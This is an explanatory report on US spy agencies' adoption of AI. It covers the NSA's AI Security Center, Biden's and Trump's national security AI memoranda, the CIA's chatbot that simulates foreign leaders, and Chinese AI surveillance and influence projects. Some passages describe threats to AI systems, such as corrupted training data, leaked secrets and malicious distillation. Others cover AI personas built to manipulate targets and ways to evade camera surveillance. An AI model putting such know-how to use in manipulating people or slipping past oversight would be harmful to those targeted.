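# Julian E. Barnes's reporting on how US spy agencies adopt artificial intelligence

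## Barnes, the spy agencies and the rules they started from

Julian E. Barnes is a national security reporter for The New York Times who covers the American intelligence agencies. He joined the paper's Washington bureau in 2018. Before that, according to his Times biography, he wrote about security for The Wall Street Journal from Brussels and Washington, and he has also covered the military for The Los Angeles Times and U.S. News & World Report. Since 2023 he has reported on how the American agencies and their Chinese rivals adopt artificial intelligence (AI).

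Few of Barnes's articles are about AI. The Japan Times, which reprints his work, lists 20 of his articles from August 2023 to June 2024. Most are about Russia, Ukraine or the Middle East, two are about UFOs, and one mentions AI. The agencies disclose little about their software, and a handful of articles cannot cover most of what they do with it.

### What the agencies do, and where AI comes in

The US intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations, of which three matter most here. The CIA mainly gathers intelligence from people. Its officers go abroad, often undercover, and recruit foreigners who can supply secrets on subjects such as terrorism, economics and cyber threats (Defense One, 2026). The agency also employs analysts who write for the president and other policymakers. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. It also has a defensive job,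 because its director is the "national manager" for national security systems, the government networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 organisations and sets policy for them.

In *AI and Expertise*, published in a CIA journal, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin writes that policymakers cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings, so they delegate both their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. The sensing is called collection, and it relies on recruited sources, satellite photographs and intercepted messages. The sense-making is called analysis. Operations are what the agencies do in the field, including running the sources.

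Spy agencies can use AI in collection, to translate intercepts or pick out missile launchers in satellite images. In analysis, a model can summarise cables, look for contradictions between them and draft a report. In operations, it can help an officer find a promising recruit or help a hacker write code. An analyst can check a translation against the recording, but a model's judgement based on several hundred cables is harder to check, and an operation may leave no time for checking.

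Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, describes about six engineers from the AI company Anthropic working on site at the NSA to apply Mythos, the company's restricted cybersecurity model, to intelligence work. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has confirmed whether the NSA uses the model in offensive missions.

### The articles and their sources

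Three of Barnes's articles deal with the Chinese side:

- **December 28, 2023.** "Chinese spy agency rising to challenge the CIA", in the Japan Times reprint, describes how the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has improved through better training, a bigger budget and advanced technology, AI included. The newspaper's index puts it under Barnes's name and gives no co-authors.
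- **August 6, 2025.** Barnes (2025), in *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare*, reported that a Chinese company had collected data on members of Congress and other influential Americans. He has the sole byline.
- **June 1, 2026.** Barnes (2026), in *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, described a Chinese company's struggle to build predictive surveillance technology while US restrictions were in place. Again he is the only author.

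His American subjects include a CIA chatbot, the removal of the NSA's chief data scientist and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The articles of August 2025 and June 2026 both rely on outside research. For the earlier one, Barnes reported what researchers had found in documents from the company. Such research can establish that a document exists and what it contains, and other specialists can check it, but it is weaker evidence of what happened next. A company's papers record ambitions and sales pitches along with results, so a plan to profile American politicians does not show that a Chinese spy service bought the profiles or found them useful. The June 2026 article is a useful reminder that plans can falter, since it is about a firm that had trouble making its product.

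Statements by named officials are good evidence of what an agency wants the public to believe. These officials can face consequences for saying something false, but they also have a motive to promote their agency. Defense One reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told an audience that upgrading the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence was "paying dividends already". His statement establishes the CIA's position, but the results he was referring to remain classified.

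Reporters who cover spy agencies depend on anonymous officials, who can describe what their agencies would never announce. But readers cannot tell whether an official attended a meeting or heard about it later, or which side of a dispute the official is on. An anonymous account is much more credible when a second source with different interests agrees, or when a public document is consistent with it. A few such documents exist on AI at the American agencies, and the oldest concern the NSA.

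### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then head of both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, three months before the first article on the list. The NSA had just finished a study of its future use of AI. One finding was a "clear need" to work on the security of AI systems, according to Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. Nakasone thought the job belonged at the NSA because the agency already oversaw the security of classified networks and dealt with the companies that supply the military. He expected foreign adversaries to start probing American AI systems for weaknesses and steal the technology where they could.

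Nakasone defined AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", which roughly covers corrupted training data, manipulated behaviour and leaked secrets. The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private industry. He did not say who would run it or how big it would get.

*AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), an official Defense Department report, begins by describing the center as a body to oversee "the development and integration" of AI in national security systems. That description makes it easy to mistake the center for the office that brings AI into spying. Nakasone's own remarks were narrower, covering best practices, evaluation methods and frameworks for judging risk.

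The center's publications fit the narrower description. The first, which the NSA (2024) released with partner agencies that April, advised defence contractors and the owners of national security systems on how to run AI that others had built. A second set of joint guidance, from the NSA (2025), covered how to protect the data used to train and operate AI. The wider agency has put its name to other guidance. NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* list guidance from December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April 2026 the NSA (2026) published advice on AI agents with an Australian-led group. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes another sheet, which sorts supply-chain risks by six components, from training data to third-party services. All of this is advice for defenders and reveals very little about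 how the NSA uses AI to spy.

Two presidents have since given the center work that is less public. In October 2024 Joe Biden gave it 120 days to develop a capacity for rapid classified testing of AI models, to find out how far they could speed up offensive hacking. In June 2026 Donald Trump gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to set up partnerships with willing AI companies, with the NSA acting through the center. The partners may share threat intelligence, test AI systems by attacking them together and help to vet staff. Trump singled out the threat of malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The partnerships fit the center's goal, as stated on the NSA's website, of defending the nation's AI by working with industry, universities and other government agencies.

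### What Biden told the agencies to do

The testing order was part of a much broader document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on October 24, 2024, and which officials call NSM-25. It argues that private companies had produced most of the recent progress in AI, especially in large language models, and that a government too slow to use AI would lose ground to competitors.

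Most of the orders to the spy agencies were about speed. Within 30 days the Pentagon and ODNI had to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days that group had to recommend changes to the purchasing rules to speed up contracts and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Agencies planning new computing facilities had to consider designing them for the most advanced models. ODNI and the Pentagon had to write guidance that would let several agencies share one general-purpose system. Biden also told the agencies to review their policies for a list of known problems, including inaccurate outputs and "threats to analytic integrity when employing AI tools".

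He let the CIA and the NSA decide which tasks to hand to AI, within limits that the administration set out in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

The framework banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully, or to disadvantage anyone unlawfully on grounds such as race or religion. They could not use it to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone or, with narrow exceptions, to read a person's emotions. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, or estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. Agencies could not remove humans from the decisions that lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They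 also could not issue intelligence reports based only on AI output unless the reports carried an adequate warning. Several of these bans restate existing law. For example, an agency may not unlawfully suppress speech by any means. The ban on unlabelled reports was new, and it affected the main work of the CIA's analysts.

The framework allowed agencies to pursue a tier of "high-impact" uses, below the banned ones, with safeguards. A use generally counted as high-impact if an AI output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen serious risks to national security, rights or safety. The framework presumed that some activities were high-impact. Those closest to spying were labelling a person a known or suspected terrorist, identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, deploying malicious software that can rewrite itself or spread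 without human oversight, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis.

Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write down the purpose, the expected benefit and the ways the system might fail, and show that AI suited the job better than the alternatives. It had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training on the system's limits, and the agency needed a way to counter automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it. A named person stayed accountable, and the agency had to monitor the system for as long as it ran.

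Each agency needed a Chief AI Officer and a governance board within 60 days, along with officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties. It had to send an inventory of its high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser every year. The Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but first had to find in writing that following it would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

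The duties were serious, but nearly all of them depended on the agencies policing themselves. The CIA would decide whether its own use was high-impact, assess the risk and grant itself the waiver. The public would get the number of waivers, any extra categories an agency chose to add, and whatever parts of the oversight reports could stay unclassified. Nobody outside could sue, because the text created no enforceable rights. The timing was also awkward, since the 180-day deadline to start applying the safeguards fell in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term.

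### A report written by a model

A CIA analyst might have a model read several hundred cables and draft an assessment of whether a foreign government is about to devalue its currency. If she then checks the draft against the cables, reverses its main judgement and rewrites half of it, the report no longer rests solely on AI output, so neither of the rules on AI-only analysis applies. It could still be high-impact under the general test if the model's work remained a principal basis for a risky decision.

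If she had sent the draft out unchanged, looking like any other CIA report, she would have violated an outright ban in the framework. Her Chief AI Officer could not have waived the ban, because waivers covered only the safeguards for high-impact uses.

With a clear warning on the cover, the ban would not have applied, but the presumption about finished analysis would have. Finished analysis is the polished product that policymakers read, as opposed to raw reports from the field. The agency would have needed the written risk assessment, the realistic testing and the trained operator before the model produced anything for circulation, and it would have listed the use in the yearly inventory.

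The word "solely" is a problem because the framework set no minimum for how much human work takes a report out of the AI-only category. An analyst who reads the draft once, fixes a comma and signs it has arguably contributed something. The framework's safeguard against over-reliance on machines was meant for this analyst, but it was mandatory only for uses the agency had already classed as high-impact and merely encouraged for all others.

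The case may be real. Ujasusi's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report*, a blog post and so a weak source, describes a report from the spring of 2026 that a model generated in full. It argues that human sign-off at the end does not make such a report equivalent to one that an analyst wrote with AI help. That seems right as a matter of tradecraft, but it was an open question under the framework, still in force that April.

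### The replacement of June 2026

Biden's rules formally stayed in force until June 5, 2026, more than sixteen months after he left office. That day Trump signed a replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The order does not mention the framework by name, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it, since Biden commissioned it in the memorandum.

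The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old document had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The first complaint has some basis if the framework's instruction that Chief AI Officers promote equity and inclusion in governance counts as such a mandate. The second has no support in the text of Biden's memorandum, which told the working group on procurement to seek access to a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market, so any dependence on one supplier arose despite the memorandum.

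Trump strengthened the existing push for speed. The agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. They also had to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could switch off, degrade or alter a system they depended on without the government's approval.

The new order devotes much less text to limits. It forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it holds the heads of agencies responsible for compliance. It calls for common testing methods, which the NSA's director and ODNI were to help draft. It drops the earlier list of nine banned uses and the high-impact category with its duties. In their place, Trump ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office to issue a new governance policy within 90 days that stays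 close, where appropriate, to the rules for ordinary government systems. A classified annex was due on the same schedule.

Commentators disagreed about the memorandum. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it gave "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution, after Trump had first given AI companies a free hand. Two experts in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* found merits and gaps, and wanted Congress to act. Klare has a point about the direction of Trump's own policy, since the memorandum does require systems to be reliable and controllable. But EPIC's description is more accurate when the memorandum is compared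 with the framework it replaced, because general principles and a promise of future rules took the place of specific public prohibitions.

The committee's 90 days to issue its policy ended on September 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether it did so. An analyst who circulated an AI-written report in December 2026 without labelling it would break no specific rule in Trump's memorandum, but she might well break one in the classified annex or the CIA's internal regulations, which outsiders cannot read.

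## How the CIA buys and uses AI

In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Barnes reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that plays foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the article without a byline as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Barnes devoted more of the article to the agency's trouble buying software than to the chatbot.

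### A chatbot that answers as a president

Teams of CIA analysts profile foreign leaders to predict what they will do. The analysts combine intelligence from spies with public information. A profile of a president might draw on his speeches, his record in earlier jobs and a recruited aide's account of how he behaves when his generals disagree with him.

The chatbot, which took two years to develop, lets an analyst question a virtual version of the leader. Barnes gives no sample exchange, but an analyst following a border dispute might ask the virtual president how he would respond if a neighbour moved 5,000 troops to the frontier, then ask again with 50,000. The conversations help analysts with their profiles. Barnes does not report that the chatbot's answers ever reached the White House, or that any forecast based on them came true.

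Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, called the chatbot "a fantastic example of an app" that the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply. He was praising the speed of its development, not its accuracy. Eight months earlier, Bajak (2024) reported in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* that Mulchandani had compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend".

The CIA disclosed very little else. Nover pointed out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency had not named the underlying technology or any contractors, or explained how it keeps the conversations secure. Barnes gives no error rate and doesn't describe how analysts check the answers. It is also unclear whether the chatbot reads secret reports directly or whether those reports only go into the profiles that analysts write. This matters because a model with only public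 material would mostly imitate the leader's carefully crafted public persona.

### How well a model can play one person

Researchers outside the agencies have tested whether language models can imitate particular people, though their subjects were mostly ordinary members of the public. Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people for *Twin-2K-500*. They then had a model act as each person's "digital twin" and predict that person's answers on 17 tasks. The twins were right 71.72% of the time on average. That is 87.67% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers when they repeated the tasks, which implies that people were consistent roughly 82% of the time.

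Those numbers look good for the CIA, but they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from knowing the individual. People often answer alike, so a model can score well by giving everyone the common answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with a base model that had no personal information. The twins were only modestly more accurate, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that the twins Toubia's team built reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

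*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tests whether models can predict a person's answers to personality questionnaires from text that the person has written. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default guess, which a low average error could hide. GPT-4 did best, but its success was limited. Predictions that stay close to the average are a serious problem for anyone simulating a head of state, since people who take and hold power are unlikely to be average.

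The closest test to the CIA's task is *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), in which models played individual members of the parliament and predicted their votes. The models leaned centre-left, even when they were supposed to keep to a politician's own position. Extra information about a politician did help to steer them, which is encouraging for an agency that holds a lot of it. But members of the European Parliament mostly vote with their national party, which makes their votes easier to predict than a president's decision whether to start a war, where there is no party line to follow.

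None of these researchers simulated a president using secret files, and some of the models they used are now old, so the CIA's tool may be much better. The agency could find out by asking the chatbot about decisions that a leader made after the chatbot's information ends, and counting how often it is right. Without such a count, the chatbot is best used to challenge a forecast that an analyst has already made. She can ask the virtual president why her forecast is wrong, then look for evidence of anything it mentions.

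### Sorting papers and avoiding cameras

William Burns, who directed the CIA for the four years before Ratcliffe, said that better AI models helped analysts "digest the avalanche of open-source information out there", according to the article in The Star. He said the models also helped process information that the agency had acquired secretly. Burns gave no examples, but a model that can read a foreign language would help with a stolen hard drive, for instance.

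For his third example, Burns said officers were using technology the agency had developed to move through cities where authoritarian governments watch the population and foreign spies with AI-powered cameras. He did not explain how the technology works or whether it uses AI.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and runs foreign sources), explains why officers need the help. Following a trained officer once took several teams of people with vehicles, and only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras outside the officer's home and office, and in transport hubs, now do much of the surveillance, and software can search the recordings for patterns. If the officer walks past a stranger, the software can flag a possible brush pass, in which two people hand something over without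 stopping. It can also identify the stranger by face, so any place in view of a camera is useless for a meeting.

Mulligan thinks AI can also help the officer choose meeting sites and plan a surveillance detection route, a roundabout journey that reveals whether anyone is following. But the local security service can run similar software to predict the route, so he wants officers to add their own odd choices to the software's recommendations. Cameras also have limits. People drop too many paper cups in the street for a security service to search them all for hidden memory cards, but it can search every cup dropped by someone it already suspects, so an officer's cover becomes more important.

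Ratcliffe (2025) told the Senate at his confirmation hearing that constant technical surveillance was creating "unprecedented challenges" for human intelligence, a view Burns shared.

### Selling to a customer who cannot say what it wants

Secrecy and bureaucracy make it hard for companies to sell software to the CIA, Barnes explained in the article that The Star reprinted. The CIA classifies its needs, so an outside firm cannot easily know what to offer. A contract also requires many approvals and other steps, which filled a six-foot chart that Mulchandani unrolled for visitors to his workspace. Each rule had a reason, often an earlier contract that went wrong, but together the rules kept companies away.

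The agency had also long believed that it could build everything itself. Soon after becoming director, Burns asked Dawn Meyerriecks, who had run the CIA's science and technology directorate from 2014 to 2021, to review the agency's efforts. She concluded that there was "really no reason" the CIA could not adopt and adapt commercial technology, some of it designed to keep information secure.

The CIA recognised part of the problem about 25 years ago, when it helped found In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture capital fund that invests in companies with technology the agencies might use. In-Q-Tel helped expand Palantir, the data analytics firm, and the company whose product became Google Earth. A venture fund is a good way to reach young companies, but by 2025 the CIA also wanted offers from established firms and start-ups with other investors. Those offers still had to go through the steps on the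 six-foot chart.

By the time Barnes wrote, Burns had created a mission center to study the technology of China and other rivals, and had hired Mulchandani as the agency's first chief technology officer. Juliane Gallina, who led the directorate of digital innovation, said the agency had declassified some material to "expose a little bit" of its problems to companies. Mulchandani had also replaced his small, dark offices on the leadership's floor with open rooms and movable desks, hoping to make visiting entrepreneurs feel at home.

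The CIA was still reviewing its purchasing rules and trying to cut them, which Barnes expected to take years. Mulchandani believed that the new rooms would change the culture, but this seems optimistic because they would not shorten security reviews.

### Ratcliffe's purchasing rules

At his hearing, Ratcliffe said that the CIA had "struggled to keep pace" as innovation moved to private companies, but he praised Burns's work and promised to expand it. Thirteen months later, the CIA (2026) announced a new acquisition framework. Under it, the agency vets vendors centrally, uses a simpler process to authorise software to run on its systems, and gives officials clearer ways to bring in prototypes.

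In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said on June 30 that before he took over, buying a new technology for the whole agency took as long as 24 months on average, and a security assessment took at least nine more. He said the CIA was now "moving towards" completing most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. He had also set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact.

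The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* treats the six months as something the CIA had already achieved, but in Ratcliffe's prepared text it is a goal. The 400 purchases are also hard to judge, because he did not say how large they were, how many involved AI or how many the agency used to make in the same time. The new rules and office exist, but only the CIA can measure how much faster they have made it, and its director has an obvious interest in showing an improvement.

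Ratcliffe also reorganised the directorate that Gallina had led. It became the Directorate of Mission Systems and dropped its open-source and offensive hacking duties to concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Its staff are helping to standardise the CIA's data so that officers can search across collections. AI models need this too, because they can only find connections between reports they have access to.

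In the same speech, Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". He said that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" because no approach to new technology is risk-free, but he did not say how the agency decides which risks are smart.

### AI coworkers and a machine-written report

In a speech on April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised analysts AI "coworkers". According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these tools will be built into the agency's analytic platforms and will help sort incoming material, flag trends, edit drafts and check them against the agency's standards for analysis. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. He expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry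 out tasks with little supervision. Speaking during the government's dispute with Anthropic, he also said he wanted several suppliers so that no single company's "whims" could limit the agency.

Ellis promised that the AI coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking, but he also said they would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. Writing those conclusions is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a model's conclusion may well look for reasons to keep it.

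Ellis also said the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, which is much better evidence than the blog post about such a report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes a report with no human involvement, which Government Executive's account of the speech does not support. Someone may have chosen the subject, selected the sources or read the draft before it went out, and under Biden's framework those details could have decided which rules applied. Ellis did not disclose the report's subject or quality.

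The agency wants all its officers to have AI tools. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*, Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, describes a plan to make AI available "all the time" in everyday work. Her strategy also includes responsible use, with standards and testing, but she gives no test results.

### Speed, caution and human sources

Supporters of rapid AI adoption argue that slow agencies will become useless. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence community could find itself obsolete "before it knows it". The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the policy group that hosted Ellis's speech, makes a similar argument about human spying in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025). It fears that agencies that fail to adopt AI will become irrelevant to policymakers and lose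 to rivals that do. But it wants an accountable person to make the final decisions to recruit sources, give them tasks or take serious risks with their safety.

Ratcliffe takes the same position. According to Enikos' *CIA* (2026), he repeated on December 5, 2026, that whoever wins today's technology race will lead the world, and added that people must continue to make the final decisions.

The case for speed is strongest for purchasing, because software that takes 33 months to arrive is already out of date and the delay makes nobody safer. The case is weaker for the security assessment, because a model that reads reports from informants has access to details that could get them killed. It is weakest for analysis, where the published studies give good reason to test a simulation of a leader before relying on the simulation. The CIA could buy AI tools quickly and still take time to test them,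 but Ratcliffe did not explain in his June speech how the agency checks their accuracy.

Mulligan is cautious about something else, the idea that AI will make human sources unnecessary. He expects them to become more valuable, for three reasons:

- **Scarcity.** AI will make technical collection cheap, as commercial satellites have already done for imagery, so rivals will be able to match much of what the United States collects. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. Gamblers who first used statistics made fortunes, but now everyone has the statistics and the advantage comes from what they miss. Secrets that only a person can supply will be worth more, and his examples include the intentions of foreign leaders. A virtual president can suggest what the real one might do, while an aide may know what he decided this morning.
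- **Disinformation.** A government could hide its real phone calls among ten times as many fakes. Intercepts alone would then be worthless, but a source inside the ministry could say which calls took place.
- **Secure contact.** If deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking make electronic messages untrustworthy, a package left at an agreed spot still works.

Mulligan himself describes a weakness in the second argument. A dishonest source can give an AI model his ministry's structure and his own past reports, and use it to invent plausible secrets to sell. If the CIA believed him, the false information could end up in a leader's profile and perhaps in the chatbot's answers.

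Cameras make well-placed human sources more valuable but also harder to meet, and Mulligan does not show that the CIA can recruit enough of them. As remedies, he would train every case officer in the basics of AI, use AI to check on sources, and consider having an AI system screen strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets. He also sees a growing role for officers who work abroad without diplomatic cover, whom the people monitoring the cameras have less reason to follow.

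## The fear of falling behind China

The coverage of Chinese AI begins with the same cameras that make life difficult for CIA officers. Four sets of findings, published between December 2023 and June 2026, describe what China's spies, soldiers and security contractors want from AI. They contain good evidence of what China wants but much less about what its tools can do. Because American officials, including Burns and Ratcliffe, often speak of a race, readers could easily mistake the findings for proof that the United States is losing it.

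### Dossiers from the embassy district

During the pandemic, officers of the Ministry of State Security complained to Chinese contractors about the surveillance cameras in Beijing's embassy district. The cameras tracked foreign diplomats, military officers and spies, but the ministry also asked for an AI program that would compile an instant dossier on every person of interest in the area and analyse their behaviour, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Spy Agency Rising to Challenge the C.I.A* (2023). The program would use information from databases and scores of cameras, including licence plates, phone data and contacts. The ministry would use the profiles to choose targets and to find their networks and weaknesses.

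Suppose a camera reads the plate of a diplomat's car outside the same restaurant on three Thursdays, and phone records place the same Chinese official there each time. Someone watching the camera would see only a parked car, but software that combined the two records could add the official's name to the diplomat's dossier.

The newspaper obtained internal memos of the meetings, which are strong evidence that the ministry made the request. But its claim that the ministry now has the system and uses it to track American spies comes from US officials and one person with knowledge of the transaction, who insisted that the paper not name the contractors. The extra source helps, but without the firms' names, outsiders can't look for their contracts or patents.

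There is good reason to doubt how much the AI adds. Matching plates and phones does not require advanced AI, and contractors tend to call their databases intelligent. The article gives no error rate and no case in which a dossier exposed an American officer. It describes several Chinese operations, including a fake consulting firm that advertised jobs online and the recruitment of an American student who then applied to the CIA, but it attributes none of them to AI. According to the Times, much of the ministry's improvement came from training, money and bolder provincial bureaus.

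### What the army's paperwork reveals

Eighteen months later, Haver (2025) examined generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, in the military intelligence work of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The study, *Artificial Eyes*, was written for the security company Recorded Future. Haver's team read military newspapers and journals, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' promotional material, mostly from 2023 onwards.

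The most ambitious patent belongs to a research academy of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, which applied for it in October 2024. The engineers start from ChatGLM, a Chinese open-source language model, and propose to specialise it in several steps:

1. They collect material from public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons.
2. They organise each kind in its own way, for example by mapping the relationships between agents and their contacts.
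3. They build nine datasets from the results, including one of intelligence reports and one on tactics.
4. Military specialists check and supplement a set of training examples drawn from those nine, and the engineers train the model further on it.
5. A separate store of recent intelligence, updated in real time, feeds the model when someone asks it a question.

The applicants wrote that the model could support every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating finished reports. But a patent application describes a design, and the engineers could have written this one without seeing an informant's report.

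The procurement records are better evidence of use, and they suggest more modest use. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the records of the PLA and the defence industry, but only three likely cases of someone buying or trying to buy it for intelligence. One buyer wanted a service to collect and translate internet data, answer questions about it and write reports. Another wanted early warning of infectious disease from online data. The third, a shipbuilding research institute under US export restrictions, wanted tools to process documents for scientific intelligence, probably using technology from OpenAI. A market research firm might buy similar tools. Fifteen more cases were plausible, but the records had too little detail to confirm them.

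The PLA moved quickly once DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released strong models around the start of 2025. By late May the records contained more than 150 references to DeepSeek, some of them duplicates. The records do not show whether the army used the models for intelligence. The evidence for that is a claim by a contractor, TRS, that it had supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based tool for open-source intelligence. TRS reported only about $3.4 million in revenue from its whole open-source intelligence business in 2024.

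Haver's study did not test any technical claims, and Haver warns that companies selling these tools have reason to exaggerate. Chinese writers often say "large model" without making clear whether the system is generative, so the team counted only cases where other evidence confirmed that it was. Haver concludes that outsiders do not yet know how far the PLA will adopt generative AI for intelligence, or how well it will work. The study covers the military, so it cannot show whether the Ministry of State Security's dossier system works well.

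### The GoLaxy and Geedge files

In an August 2025 article on propaganda, Barnes reported that the Chinese company GoLaxy had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of Congress. He drew on current and former US officials and researchers' documents. GoLaxy had not mounted a campaign in the United States, but former officials said American spy agencies were watching it for signs of one.

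The researchers were Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, and their collection ran to nearly 400 pages (Vanderbilt University, 2025). *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how GoLaxy gathers social media posts, builds profiles of the people it wants to influence, and approaches them through AI personas that adapt to each target. Someone who often posts about rising rents, for example, might hear from a friendly persona that shares the complaint and blames the government in Taipei.

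It is less certain how close GoLaxy is to the Chinese state. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, and the documents indicate that it has worked for senior intelligence, party and military bodies. However, Defense One (2025) noted that there was no public confirmation of direct government control. Vanderbilt has put the files online as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so other specialists can examine them, unlike the memos from the embassy district. The files cannot easily show whether GoLaxy changed anyone's mind. Barnes writes in his article that China has long been worse at foreign influence operations than Russia, and the officials and experts he cites say only that AI could help China.

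His June 2026 article is based on another leak that the same two researchers analysed. Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring the internet, and has exported its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. In its research teams' minutes and progress reports, Benson and Goldstein found plans to use large language models to combine people's location histories, browsing and social ties. The aim was to profile individuals labelled "harmful" in the company's files and predict what they would do next, and with whom.

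Prediction of this kind is hard because few people are planning anything. If one person in 10,000 will organise a protest, and the software judges organisers and everyone else correctly 99% of the time, then in a city of a million it would flag 99 of the 100 organisers and 9,999 other people. A police state might accept that. Benson and Goldstein argue that even inaccurate predictions help a government repress people, because the mistakes spread fear too. A list that is 99% wrong would be much less useful to a spy service with a few surveillance teams.

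Geedge also ran short of computing power. The United States banned exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with a slower version, the A800, and Washington restricted that too a year later. In files from 2024, the most recent in the leak, Geedge's researchers discuss "GPU limitations" (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models). They then returned to knowledge graphs, an older kind of database that stores people, places and the links between them, and looked for ways to get more out of the A800s they already had.

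Benson and Goldstein conclude that the export controls slowed the company. The timing fits and the engineers complained about chips, so the controls probably mattered. But a knowledge graph is a sensible way to record who knows whom, so the engineers might have built one even with plenty of chips. The two researchers also use the case to argue for stricter controls, and concede that the systems' current abilities are unclear.

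### From Chinese ambition to American decline

Getting from these findings to "the United States is falling behind" takes four premises:

- China is investing in AI for intelligence.
- The tools it gets for the money work.
- American agencies adopt AI more slowly.
- The resulting gap matters for intelligence.

The evidence of Chinese investment is strong. Memos, patents, tenders and two leaks all support it, and they come from separate organisations. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (Deccan Chronicle, November 2026) carried a news agency's account of a report that the Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under its minister, Chen Yixin, to obtain advanced chips, partly by helping Chinese companies smuggle them in. Chen's leadership of the group suggests that he considers the work important. This evidence does not show how much China spends or whether it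 spends more than the United States.

Whether the tools work is much less clear. None of the four sets of findings includes a test of a Chinese system. FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI* (2025), from a Washington think tank, comes somewhat closer. It discusses an OpenAI report on a Chinese operation that used commercial AI tools and argues that such tools can increase the speed, the scale "and possibly the success" of efforts to recruit sources online. The "possibly" is warranted, because an officer who can write 500 recruitment messages in an afternoon saves time but still needs someone with access to secrets to reply. American agencies can also buy commercial tools.

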